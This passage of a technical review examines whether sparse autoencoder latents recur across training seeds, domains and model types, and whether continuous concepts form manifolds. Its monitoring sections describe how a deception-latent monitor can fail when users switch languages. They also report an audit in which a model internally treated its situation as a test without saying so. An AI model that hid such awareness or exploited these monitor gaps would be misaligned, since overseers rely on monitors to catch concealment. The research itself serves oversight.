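Researchers can make a similar mistake when they compare models instead of texts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg matched the latents of their two embedding models by activity, because the two models' directions lie in different spaces. Of the 131,072 latents in each dictionary, about 11,000 matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5. The remaining latents aren't necessarily unique to one model, because many latents in a wide dictionary fail to match even in a second run on the same model.

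A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one joint dictionary for two models. Each latent has a single value on an input but a separate decoder direction for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the L1 penalty itself can produce latents with a near-zero decoder direction for one model, so such a latent does not necessarily belong only to the other model.

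A simplified case shows how. Suppose a feature has strength $s$ in one of the models and the crosscoder represents it there with strength $w$, at a cost of

$$(s-w)^2 + \lambda w$$

The best choice is $w = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model gets $w = 0.95$, while the same feature with strength 0.04 in the base model gets $w = 0$. The feature then looks as if chat training created it, although training only strengthened it. Minder and colleagues also found cases in which the base model represented the concept, but the crosscoder used other latents for it in that model. They recommend measuring directly how well a latent that seems unique to one model explains the other model's activations, and found that BatchTopK crosscoders made far fewer of these errors.

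The same check would work for text. Before calling a latent specific to medicine, researchers could add it to the general dictionary and see whether it also reduces the error on ordinary text where the concept appears.

### An existing latent in a new domain

Even with a fixed dictionary, two latents can look alike on one topic and different on another. Suvorikova and colleagues tested this by running the same trained SAEs on children's stories about animals and about family, with 768 excerpts for each topic. The average transport cost between TinyStories-1M dictionaries was 2.6% higher on family stories. With 20 seeds, all 190 pairs of dictionaries differed more on family stories than on animal stories.

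A topic can raise the overall matching cost by shifting energy towards latents that never matched well, or by changing how closely the latents' activity agrees. To separate these effects, Suvorikova and colleagues combined the energy weights from one topic with the matching costs from the other. About 64% of the difference came from the weights, because family stories put more energy on latents that matched poorly between runs anyway. The other 36% came from the matching costs. When they gave every latent the same weight, the difference was no longer clear.

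The topic words explain little of this difference. Excluding the 3.4% of tokens on the topic lists left 78% of it, which suggests that the topics also differed in style or grammar. Individual pairs of latents were quite sensitive to topic. In 91 of 120 tests, the fraction of one latent that the plan assigned to another changed significantly between the animals and family topics.

The larger models showed no clear average difference, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In GPT-2, with five seeds, the latents' activity agreed less on family stories, while the energy shifted towards latents that matched better. These results measure agreement between dictionaries, so they don't show directly that any one latent changed its meaning. But a researcher who has matched two latents on one topic should match them again before relying on the result for another.

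After a larger change of domain, a dictionary's latents can stay active but explain much less of the variance. The general SAE that Koriagin and colleagues trained on Qwen explained 71.9% of the variance on general text, most of it English, but only 34.8% on Japanese. An average of 58 latents were active on Japanese, compared with 50 on general text, so counting active latents would not have revealed the problem. Dorrell found nested pairs of latents in GPT-2 only on French, German and code, which is consistent with this.

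A safety monitor that reads a "deception" latent could fail in this way if users switch to a language that was rare in the SAE's training text. The latent might fail to activate because the dictionary no longer describes the activation, even if the model represents deception as it does in English. High reconstruction error on the new text is an easy-to-compute warning of this problem. But even when the error is low, the latent could still miss cases that other latents now cover. Testing the monitor requires labelled examples of deception in the new language and a comparison with a simple classifier trained on the same activations.

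## Whether reproducible latents matter to the model

A latent can return in every SAE training run even if the model's later layers don't use its direction. Researchers can test this by removing latents and measuring the change in the model's output. They can also train SAEs on networks with random weights, which have learned no concepts, to see which signs of a successful SAE appear anyway.

### Removing stable and unstable latents

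Gerasimov and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In a GPT-2 dictionary, they set to zero random groups of either stable latents, which appear in nearly every run, or unstable latents, which appear in hardly any other run. They then measured how much variance the reconstruction still explained and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reconstruction replaced its own activation.

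Unstable latents are active less often, so removing equal numbers would make the stable group look more important. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still had a far larger effect on both explained variance and predictions. Removing many unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and made predictions only modestly worse.

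Stable latents are active about 2.4 times as often, but the factor of four more than makes up for this, so the unstable group still loses about 1.6 times as many activations. The factor doesn't correct for strength, though. A latent's share of the reconstruction grows with the square of its value, so stable latents would need to be only about 28% stronger to offset the difference in the number of activations removed, and the strongest latents do tend to be stable. Some of the gap may therefore arise because removing a larger part of a vector does more damage, whatever that part represents. A stricter test would remove equally large parts of the vector for both groups.

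The result for explained variance is also less surprising than it looks. SAE training minimises reconstruction error, so a direction that reduces the error a lot will turn up in most runs. The prediction result is better evidence, because these SAEs were never trained on next-token loss. But it is an average over all tokens, so a latent for words beginning with "Tro" could matter a great deal on those words and hardly affect it. The experiment also leaves out the latents that fall between the two groups.

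Stable latents were also much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in a dictionary trained on the next layer. This is weak evidence that the model uses them. Each layer of GPT-2 adds its output to the vector it receives, so a direction can persist from layer to layer even if the model doesn't use it.

### Whether an ablation carries over to another seed

Comparisons between groups don't show whether one particular latent and its match do the same job. Karl Li tested this on vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, published in November 2026. These models divide an image into patches and hold one vector per patch at each layer. Li's output test has three steps:

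1. Remove latent $i$'s contribution from every vector at one layer, run the later layers, and record the change in the model's output, $\delta_i$.
2. Start again from the original activations and do the same with the latent's match in an SAE trained from another seed, giving $\delta'_i$. Hungarian matching on decoder directions determines the pairs.
3. Compare the two changes over a set of images:

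$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta'_i - \delta_i\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_i\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match with no effect would score 1, and one with the right effect at half the size would score exactly 0.25. If the two changes are equally large everywhere and always differ by the same angle, the pair passes only if that angle is at most about 29 degrees.

In each setting, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and paired them with their matches in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, the second of which was trained on images paired with text. In the table, a strong match has decoder and encoder cosines that both exceed 0.7. Li used the last setting to develop the test, so its figures deserve somewhat less weight.

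| Model and layer | Latents | Strong matches | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 89% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 (development) | 6,144 | 51% | 41% | 80% |

Almost no pairs passed in the controls. In each of the first three settings, none of the 3,200 pairs passed when the second SAE had fixed random decoder directions. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. One pair passed when the second SAE was trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. A lenient test therefore doesn't explain the passes. However, fewer latents passed with all four of their matches (8%, 33% and 58% in the first three settings).

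At equal width, the share of DINOv2 pairs that pass rises from 12% at layer 6 to 41% at layer 11. Most of the rise is because strong matches are two and a half times as common at layer 11. Strong matches also pass more often there, perhaps because a change at layer 11 goes through only one more layer, compared with six for a change at layer 6. Gerasimov and colleagues also found more stable latents in GPT-2's later layers. But two layers are too few to establish a trend, and the layer 6 SAEs were unusually dense, with 552 latents active per vector.

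### How well cosines predict the result

A high decoder cosine alone doesn't guarantee that a pair passes. Li copied each SAE and shuffled the copy's encoder weights, but kept its decoder directions. Every latent had a decoder cosine of 1 with its match, but none of the 640 pairs passed, because the matched latents were active on different patches.

Using both cosines works much better. Li fitted a rule on the development setting that predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. It misclassified only 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the other settings. Most of its errors were rejections of pairs that passed. At layer 6 of DINOv2, for example, it rejected 53 of the 304 pairs that passed and accepted only four that failed.

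A decoder threshold of 0.96 is far stricter than the usual 0.7. The reason is clear from the difference between what the two latents add at the layer itself. If $c$ is their decoder cosine, $\rho$ their co-activation and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the relative squared error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Even with the best possible $r$, this error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore differ by at least 51% at the layer, even if they are active on the same patches. An error of 25% or less requires a $c\rho$ of at least 0.87. Many of the latents that other studies count as recurring would probably fail such a test.

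When Li used this error at the layer to predict the result of the output test, again with a limit of 0.25, the number of wrong predictions fell to between 23 and 34 per setting. At layer 6, the prediction took about a hundredth of a second per pair, compared with just over a second for the output test. But it can't fully replace the output test, because one pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on a new set of images.

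Li also tested whether splitting caused the failures. If a latent had split into several pieces in the other SAE, removing all the pieces should have the same effect as removing the latent. Allowing up to eight latents as a replacement added at most five passing pairs per setting. Even a fitted combination of all the latents in the other SAE allowed at most 11 failing pairs without a strong match to pass. So most latents without a good counterpart in these dictionaries had not simply split into pieces.

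Passing the test shows that an intervention is reproducible, but the intervention may still have little effect on the model. The error is measured relative to the size of the first change, so two latents with the same tiny effect pass. The weakest sampled latent at layer 6 changed the output by only about 0.1% of the output's length. Later layers will also usually respond almost identically to two latents that add nearly the same vectors, so most passes mainly confirm that the latents are alike.

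It is also unclear whether the matched latents mean the same thing to a person. Li tried to name them from labelled objects in the images, but found no suitable label for more than 90% of them. The SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, so more data could raise the pass rates. The same test would be more relevant to safety work if it were run on language models.

### Plausible explanations from untrained networks

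Researchers often judge a latent by having a language model explain it and then testing how well the explanation predicts the latent's activity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this method can tell a trained model from an untrained one. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had weights drawn at random with the same average and spread as the trained weights.

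Each explanation's score came from a language model, which read passages with certain tokens marked and judged in which passages the marks fitted the explanation. Scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, so the input had no consistent structure.

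This can happen because a random network may pass on structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions $d_j$ with values $z_j$. Multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_j z_j d_j = \sum_j z_j\,(W d_j)$$

which is a sparse sum with the same values and new directions. An SAE can then find a latent for the word "Monday" in a network that has learned nothing about days. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

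The explanation "active on the word Monday" may accurately describe the text that activates such a latent without showing whether the model learned the concept. A latent that also responds to "the day after Sunday" would be better evidence that it did. Heap and colleagues measured something similar by looking at how many different tokens activate each latent. In trained models, latents responded to more varied tokens in later layers, while in random models they mostly continued to respond to one or a few.

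By contrast, agreement between seeds clearly separated trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, and unstable latents dominated across a wide range of matching thresholds. Many latents still had high-scoring explanations.

Stable latents don't prove that the model learned the features they represent, because separately trained SAEs can also find matching latents in synthetic data made from a few sparse directions, with no language model involved. The random GPT-2 may have given unstable latents partly because its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionary only 16,384 latents, so each run learned latents for different tokens. If so, a random network with a much smaller vocabulary might give stable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't report testing one. For now, low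 stability is a better reason to doubt a latent than high stability is to trust it.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

Another control keeps the trained model but freezes or restricts part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with either the encoder or the decoder directions frozen at their random initial values. In a third version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial value.

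| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most here because it comes from interventions on the model. Researchers can change a particular fact in the model's output about as well with a partly random dictionary as with a trained one. A successful edit doesn't show that the latents used for it are the model's own units, since several arbitrary directions together may be enough to make the same change.

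The third version is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a learned feature, so the version's good scores don't mean that learning is irrelevant. A dictionary with fully random decoder directions would be easy to detect by retraining with another seed. At the width used for Gemma, if the directions were drawn uniformly at random, the best match between seeds would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09.

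Korznikov and colleagues also show that SAEs with similar reconstruction quality can differ widely in how many true features they recover. They generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

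A good explanation is a reason to investigate a latent, but it doesn't establish that the latent is a feature. Researchers should first run the same explanation method on a random network to see what score to expect without learning. They can then retrain the autoencoder with other seeds to test whether the latent depends on the seed, and remove the latent to test whether the model's output depends on it. A poor explanation doesn't rule out a feature, since the model may use one that people find hard to describe.

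### Choosing a dictionary for the task

One response is to stop looking for the model's true units. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task, and Paulo and Belrose treat an SAE as one useful way to divide up activations. On this view, helping with a task is enough to justify a dictionary, as long as nobody claims that it lists the model's concepts.

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs more for discovering concepts than for acting on known ones, based on published results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tried 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers using SAE latents did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting and fine-tuning were both better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept.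 The classification result makes sense, since a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from.

SAEs have done better when the researcher's goal is to find the concept. Movva and colleagues (2025) used them to look for properties of news headlines that predict how many readers click. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, picked the latents that predicted clicks, and turned each latent's explanation into a hypothesis. Raters found these hypotheses more helpful than those from other methods. Researchers can label headlines for the proposed property and test the hypothesis without using the latent.

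That last step makes instability much less harmful. Even if a latent is unreliable or appears with only one seed, testing the hypothesis on labelled headlines can still show whether it is right. The main drawback is that one dictionary will miss concepts that another would have suggested, though training several reduces this problem. The pragmatic position is therefore sound for this kind of work, because the evidence for each hypothesis comes from the labelled data.

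### Why safety monitoring needs more

Safety monitoring usually lacks that second check. A person can label a headline as surprising, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's output whether the model was concealing something. Monitoring for deception also means looking for a concept chosen in advance, the task on which SAEs have done worst. Peng and colleagues themselves note that an unreliable latent directly harms detection and steering.

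The importance of reproducibility also depends on the type of claim. If a latent leads researchers to a problem that they then confirm, their finding can hold whatever the seed. If a deception latent doesn't activate, there is no finding to confirm, and the dictionary's success on another task doesn't rule out absorption or a missing latent as the cause. A pragmatist could reply that a monitor needs only a measured error rate, not a true list of concepts. That is a good reply where realistic labelled examples exist, but an error rate measured on staged deception may not hold for real deception.

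The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards the pragmatic side. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly, measuring progress by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now prioritises work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

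Lindsey's reasons also support the objection that monitoring needs more. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less, and the need for monitors that inspect activations becomes more urgent. Anthropic already runs such monitors, based partly on tools that translate activations into text, but its team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

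*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second learns to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

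This approach has no fixed dictionary, so there are no latents to match between runs. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a plausible description could still depend on the seed, or reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. Retraining the tool with another seed would test the first possibility, and training it on a network with random weights would test the second.

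## Continuous concepts: curves and subspaces as the units

Comparing latents one at a time assumes that each feature of the model has its own direction. That assumption is doubtful for concepts such as temperature, which varies continuously, or hue, which is circular. If a model represents such a concept along a curve, two SAEs might divide the curve at different points. Their latents would then not match, even though both had found the same curve.

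*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this could explain some of the disagreement between seeds. The paper calls these curves and surfaces manifolds, and proposes that interpretability research treat them as its basic units.

### Manifolds in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sets of prompts that varied in one quantity, such as the temperature outside. They recorded the activation of the last token at layer 19 and used PCA to find the main directions of variation. Temperatures formed a line, days of the week a circle, and years a helix. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Prompts with similar meanings had neighbouring activations.

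To test whether the model uses these shapes, they steered its activations along them. For temperature, they divided the range into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and interpolated between neighbouring averages to get a path of points. They then shifted the activation of a mid-range prompt to each point and recorded the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot". The probabilities changed smoothly along the path.

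So this region of activation space affects the output. The experiment is weaker evidence that the curve itself matters, because gradually moving from a typical cold activation to a typical hot one would probably change the output smoothly even if the model had separate features for "cold" and "hot". A harder test would compare the path along the curve with a straight line between its ends. If the curve matters, the straight line should give odd outputs in the middle, where it leaves the curve.

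### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE captures a manifold, in the sense of Bhalla and colleagues, if a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. If the manifold fits into a flat space of $n$ dimensions, the group $S$ may have at most $n$ latents, and for every activation $x$ on the manifold

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

A circle spans two dimensions, even though a single number, the angle, locates any point on it. An ordinary SAE needs at least three latents to represent a circle centred on zero, because latents can't be negative. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart are enough, with at most two active at once.

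An SAE can also tile the manifold with many latents, each active on a limited stretch. In the extreme case, these stretches hardly overlap. In the mixed state, called dilution, many latents overlap but no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold, they added latents to the reconstruction one at a time, starting with the most useful. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the manifold needed, so they concluded that these SAEs dilute manifolds. A monitor that used only one of a manifold's latents would detect only part of the concept's range.

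Their example of years is open to another reading. Most of the SAEs had some latents that were active on years with the same last digit and others that followed the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 looks more like a separate feature for the digit, which the model could combine with one for the decade, because those years don't form one stretch of a curve.

### One circle, several dictionaries

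Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE may use only one latent at a time. Eight evenly spaced latents reconstruct the circle with an average squared error of 0.050. Turning all eight by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so the training loss doesn't favour any position, and different seeds may produce different ones. Twelve latents lower the error to 0.023 because each covers a shorter arc.

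The table compares the eight latents with a second set of eight, turned by half a step, and with a set of twelve that shares four of their directions. It gives the scores for each latent's best match.

| Second dictionary | Latents compared | Decoder cosine | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, turned by 22.5 degrees | All eight | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Twelve | The four with a shared direction | 1.00 | 0.83 |
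| Twelve | The other four | 0.97 | 0.61 |

With a co-activation threshold of 0.7, none of the eight latents recurs in the turned dictionary and half recur in the wider one. With a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7, all eight recur in both. Different tilings of a circle therefore can't explain low match rates based on decoder directions. In a plane, four evenly spaced latents are enough to give any direction a match above 0.7. In 20 dimensions it would take thousands, so different tilings better explain low match rates for objects with many dimensions or few latents.

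The latents can also end up in the same positions in every training run if the data form clusters. Text about days of the week mostly names one of seven days, so autoencoders trained with different seeds could well learn the same seven latents.

### Why training favours many narrow latents

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many latents a feature with several dimensions needs. Suppose the feature has $d$ dimensions and length $t$, and the SAE can use only $k$ latents for it at a time, with $k$ below $d$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the number of latents must be at least

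$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle and one active latent, halving the error doubles this minimum. For a feature with six dimensions, it multiplies the minimum by 32. Once $k$ reaches $d$, just $d$ latents suffice, provided their values can be negative.

In their synthetic data, tightening the sparsity limit from 64 active latents to 32 raised the number of latents needed to account for most of a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to 647. For four-dimensional features, the number stayed near eight. Tiling may therefore come from allowing too few active latents, which also caused much of the splitting in earlier experiments.

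An L1 penalty encourages tiling even when a few latents could reconstruct the feature exactly. The reason is the same as in composition, where one latent along a diagonal incurs a smaller penalty than two perpendicular ones. Every direction on a circle is the diagonal of some pair, so an extra latent always lowers the penalty for inputs near it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for the L1 penalty but not for TopK.

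### Subspaces that recur across seeds

If training with different seeds produces different directions within the same region, the region should recur even when the latents don't. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They first measured the effective rank of the latents' directions, roughly the number of dimensions they spread over. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. In groups of equal size, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents and 620 for stable ones.

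They then took the main dimensions spanned by one run's unstable latents and measured how much of another run's unstable latents lay within them. The share was nearly as large as for the first run's own unstable latents. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run also worked almost as well on another.

Unstable latents are thus not scattered at random. But even a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59% of a vector's squared length. The subspace is also far larger than any single curve. Comparing it with the directions along which GPT-2's activations vary most would show whether the unstable latents have a subspace of their own or just follow the overall shape of the data.

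Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability by building 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty had random directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. When they trained TopK SAEs from several seeds, latents for the 80 features with random directions reappeared almost every time, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. Even so, the latents for those 20 spanned subspaces that were more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

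This reproduces the pattern in GPT-2, but rotation of the latents within the plane can't fully explain it. If each run's twenty latents were spread around the plane, nearly every latent would be within 46 degrees of one in the next run. Because only a quarter reappeared, many of the learned latents must have pointed partly out of the plane or left large parts of it empty.

The 20 features were also real and separate, and the researchers could partly recover them. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and sorted the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the latents were. The method required knowing the number of features in advance, and putting the recovered directions into the SAE didn't improve its reconstruction. Even so, the result means an unstable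 latent may be a poor estimate of a separate feature, and doesn't necessarily show that only the subspace is real. The uniqueness theorems don't cover this case, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

GPT-2's unstable latents may be more like these crowded features than like a tiled curve. Many of them respond to word fragments, which are very numerous and which the model may store in relatively few dimensions.

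Bhalla and colleagues provide evidence closer to the continuous case, using optimal transport to compare different kinds of SAE trained on Llama. The decoder directions and the latents' activity on random text agreed weakly, but the latents' activity on inputs from a single manifold agreed strongly. As the researchers point out, some of that strong agreement is guaranteed, because any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve how they are arranged. The comparison also varied the type of SAE, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

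### Dictionaries of blocks

Another approach is to learn groups of directions from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call their version a block-sparse featurizer. It divides the dictionary into blocks of $b$ directions and reconstructs an activation as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ contains $b$ numbers that may be negative. In the simplest design, $S$ is the set of $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block shows which value the concept takes. Rotating a block's directions and adjusting $z_g$ to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so only the subspace has meaning.

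On synthetic sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, single blocks explained 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape, while single latents from a TopK SAE explained about 53%. The SAE was bound to score low, since one direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle. The data also exactly matched the block method's assumptions.

The evidence from the vision model DINOv3 is stronger. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe an activation at a fixed accuracy, including the bits that specify which parts of the dictionary are active. Picking 10 blocks out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits, whereas picking 30 latents out of 30,000 takes about 338. Larger blocks reduce the bits needed to specify which parts are active, but each active block takes more numbers to describe. Descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per block, and shorter than with single directions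 at every width and sparsity level tested. Blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used about three on average.

They also re-examined the well-known curve detectors in the vision model InceptionV1, where different neurons detect curves at different orientations. SAE latents divided the orientations even more finely, while a single block was active on all of them. As a test curve rotated through a full circle, the block's output circled once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These three motions accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the output's variance. The second motion repeats every 180 degrees, which explains why some neurons in the network respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by that amount.

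Dalili and Mahdavi designed a similar method for language models, called SASA, with a penalty that lets each group use fewer dimensions than it has. They compared it with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2, giving every model 24,576 directions. SASA divided its directions into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active at a time. For the ordinary SAEs, the table shows the best result among three designs (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka).

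| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption, families such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predictive performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Quality of explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first row is the fairest comparison of absorption, because it scores single coordinates for every model. In the second row, six SASA directions could count as one unit. With groups of two directions, SASA's absorption on families was 43.4%, not much better than the Matryoshka SAE's 46.4%.

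Interventions on Mistral-7B show that the groups affect the model's predictions. Removing the part of an activation in the subspace of one group for months lowered the probability of a month name as the next token from 86.1% to 40.9%, while a random control had no effect. For weekdays, the corresponding probability fell from 90.0% to 45.2%.

These experiments establish some advantages of groups, but stability across seeds is a separate matter. Dalili and Mahdavi trained three seeds on GPT-2 and used them to measure how much the scores varied. A direct test would match the blocks themselves. If $A$ and $B$ contain perpendicular unit directions for two blocks of size $b$, their overlap is

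$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i,j}(a_i\cdot b_j)^2$$

It is 1 if the blocks span the same subspace, whatever directions each run happened to choose.

Blocks could also split and merge as latents do. One SASA group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own part of the subspace. The group might be one feature for time or four separate features, and the answer could depend on the group size.

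### Grouping latents after training

Researchers can also look for groups of latents in an existing dictionary. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for sets of decoder directions that fit into the same low-dimensional subspace, whatever the angles between them. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions works poorly, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

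Bhalla and colleagues group latents by their activity instead. Simple co-activation would miss many tiles, which are rarely active together, so they fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics. It sets $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not, and assigns each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent is active, and $J_{ij}$ for the direct link between two latents. Latents that capture a manifold together have positive links, while latents that tile it and exclude each other have negative ones. Grouping latents by the absolute strength of their links can therefore find both kinds of group.

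This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Its comparison with other grouping methods used only three latents from each of three manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues consider it a workaround to group latents after training, because latents that respond to several things blur the links.

### The reply from the atomic theory

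Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that separate features can produce a manifold if their activity is correlated. They embedded all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", and selected 12 month-related latents from their largest Gemini dictionary. They then applied PCA to the latents' values, not their directions, and the dates still formed a ring. Eight colour latents reproduced the arrangement of hues. These latents were also active on texts in several languages and on paintings.

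The 12 features can produce the ring without a separate curve in the model, because a date activates some latents for neighbouring months as well as its own. As the date advances, one latent's activation falls while the next one's rises, and December leads back to January.

This makes both views compatible with the same pictures, but it doesn't favour the atomic one. Tiles with overlapping stretches would produce the same ring, and any latents that reconstruct the dates well must preserve their arrangement. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also chose the latents by exploring the data, and they left out pale and dark colours, keeping only 374 of 765. Months are a favourable case because language already divides the year into 12 named parts.

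The number of dimensions helps somewhat to tell the views apart. Suppose the 12 month features have perpendicular directions, and a date between the middles of two months activates both in proportion to how near it is to each. PCA would show a ring, but the first two components would hold only 27% of the variance, compared with all of it for a flat circle. The InceptionV1 block falls in between, at 59%. But wider overlap between separate features would also raise the share, so this measure can't settle the question alone.

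Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions recur more often, which is a more serious problem for the geometric explanation of instability. If dictionaries trained with different seeds tiled a shared region in arbitrary positions, latents with many close neighbours should recur less often.

The activity check by Lim and colleagues is stronger evidence. In the turned circle, each latent has two equally good partners in the other dictionary, with a co-activation of 0.50 for each. These latents would have passed the study's decoder test and counted as stable. But the stable latents in Pythia-70M typically had one partner with closely matching activity and no good second one. Most stable latents in that model are therefore not tiles that shift from seed to seed. The result doesn't rule out a minority that do shift, or shifting in subspaces with many dimensions, where shifted latents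 would fail the decoder test.

### An experiment to separate the views

The clearest test would use a continuous quantity without named divisions, such as sentence length, which Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama represents along a line. Researchers could train many SAEs on the same layer, varying the seed, data order, width and number of active latents one at a time. For each latent that responds to sentence length, they would record the length at which it activates most strongly and the range over which it is active.

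If the latents are atoms, their peaks should fall at the same lengths in every run and stay there as the dictionary grows, once enough latents can be active. If they are arbitrary tiles, the peaks should differ between seeds and each latent should cover a narrower range of lengths as the dictionary grows, but the whole group should still span the same subspace. The overlap score for blocks can measure how stable that subspace is, with random groups of equally active latents as a baseline.

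The experiment also needs a control for block methods. Researchers could build synthetic activations from separate, perpendicular features with correlated activity and train a block-sparse featurizer on them. If the featurizer returned a neat ring in one block, finding such a ring in a real model would be weak evidence for a continuous feature.

Interventions could then test whether the model uses separate features or a continuous one. Adding an atom's direction should have roughly the same effect wherever the activation starts on the curve, while the effect of adding a tile's direction should change with the starting point if the curve bends. The answer may well differ between concepts. For example, the model might use separate features for the seven weekdays and a continuous one for sentence length.

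## How biologists reconcile catalogues of cell types

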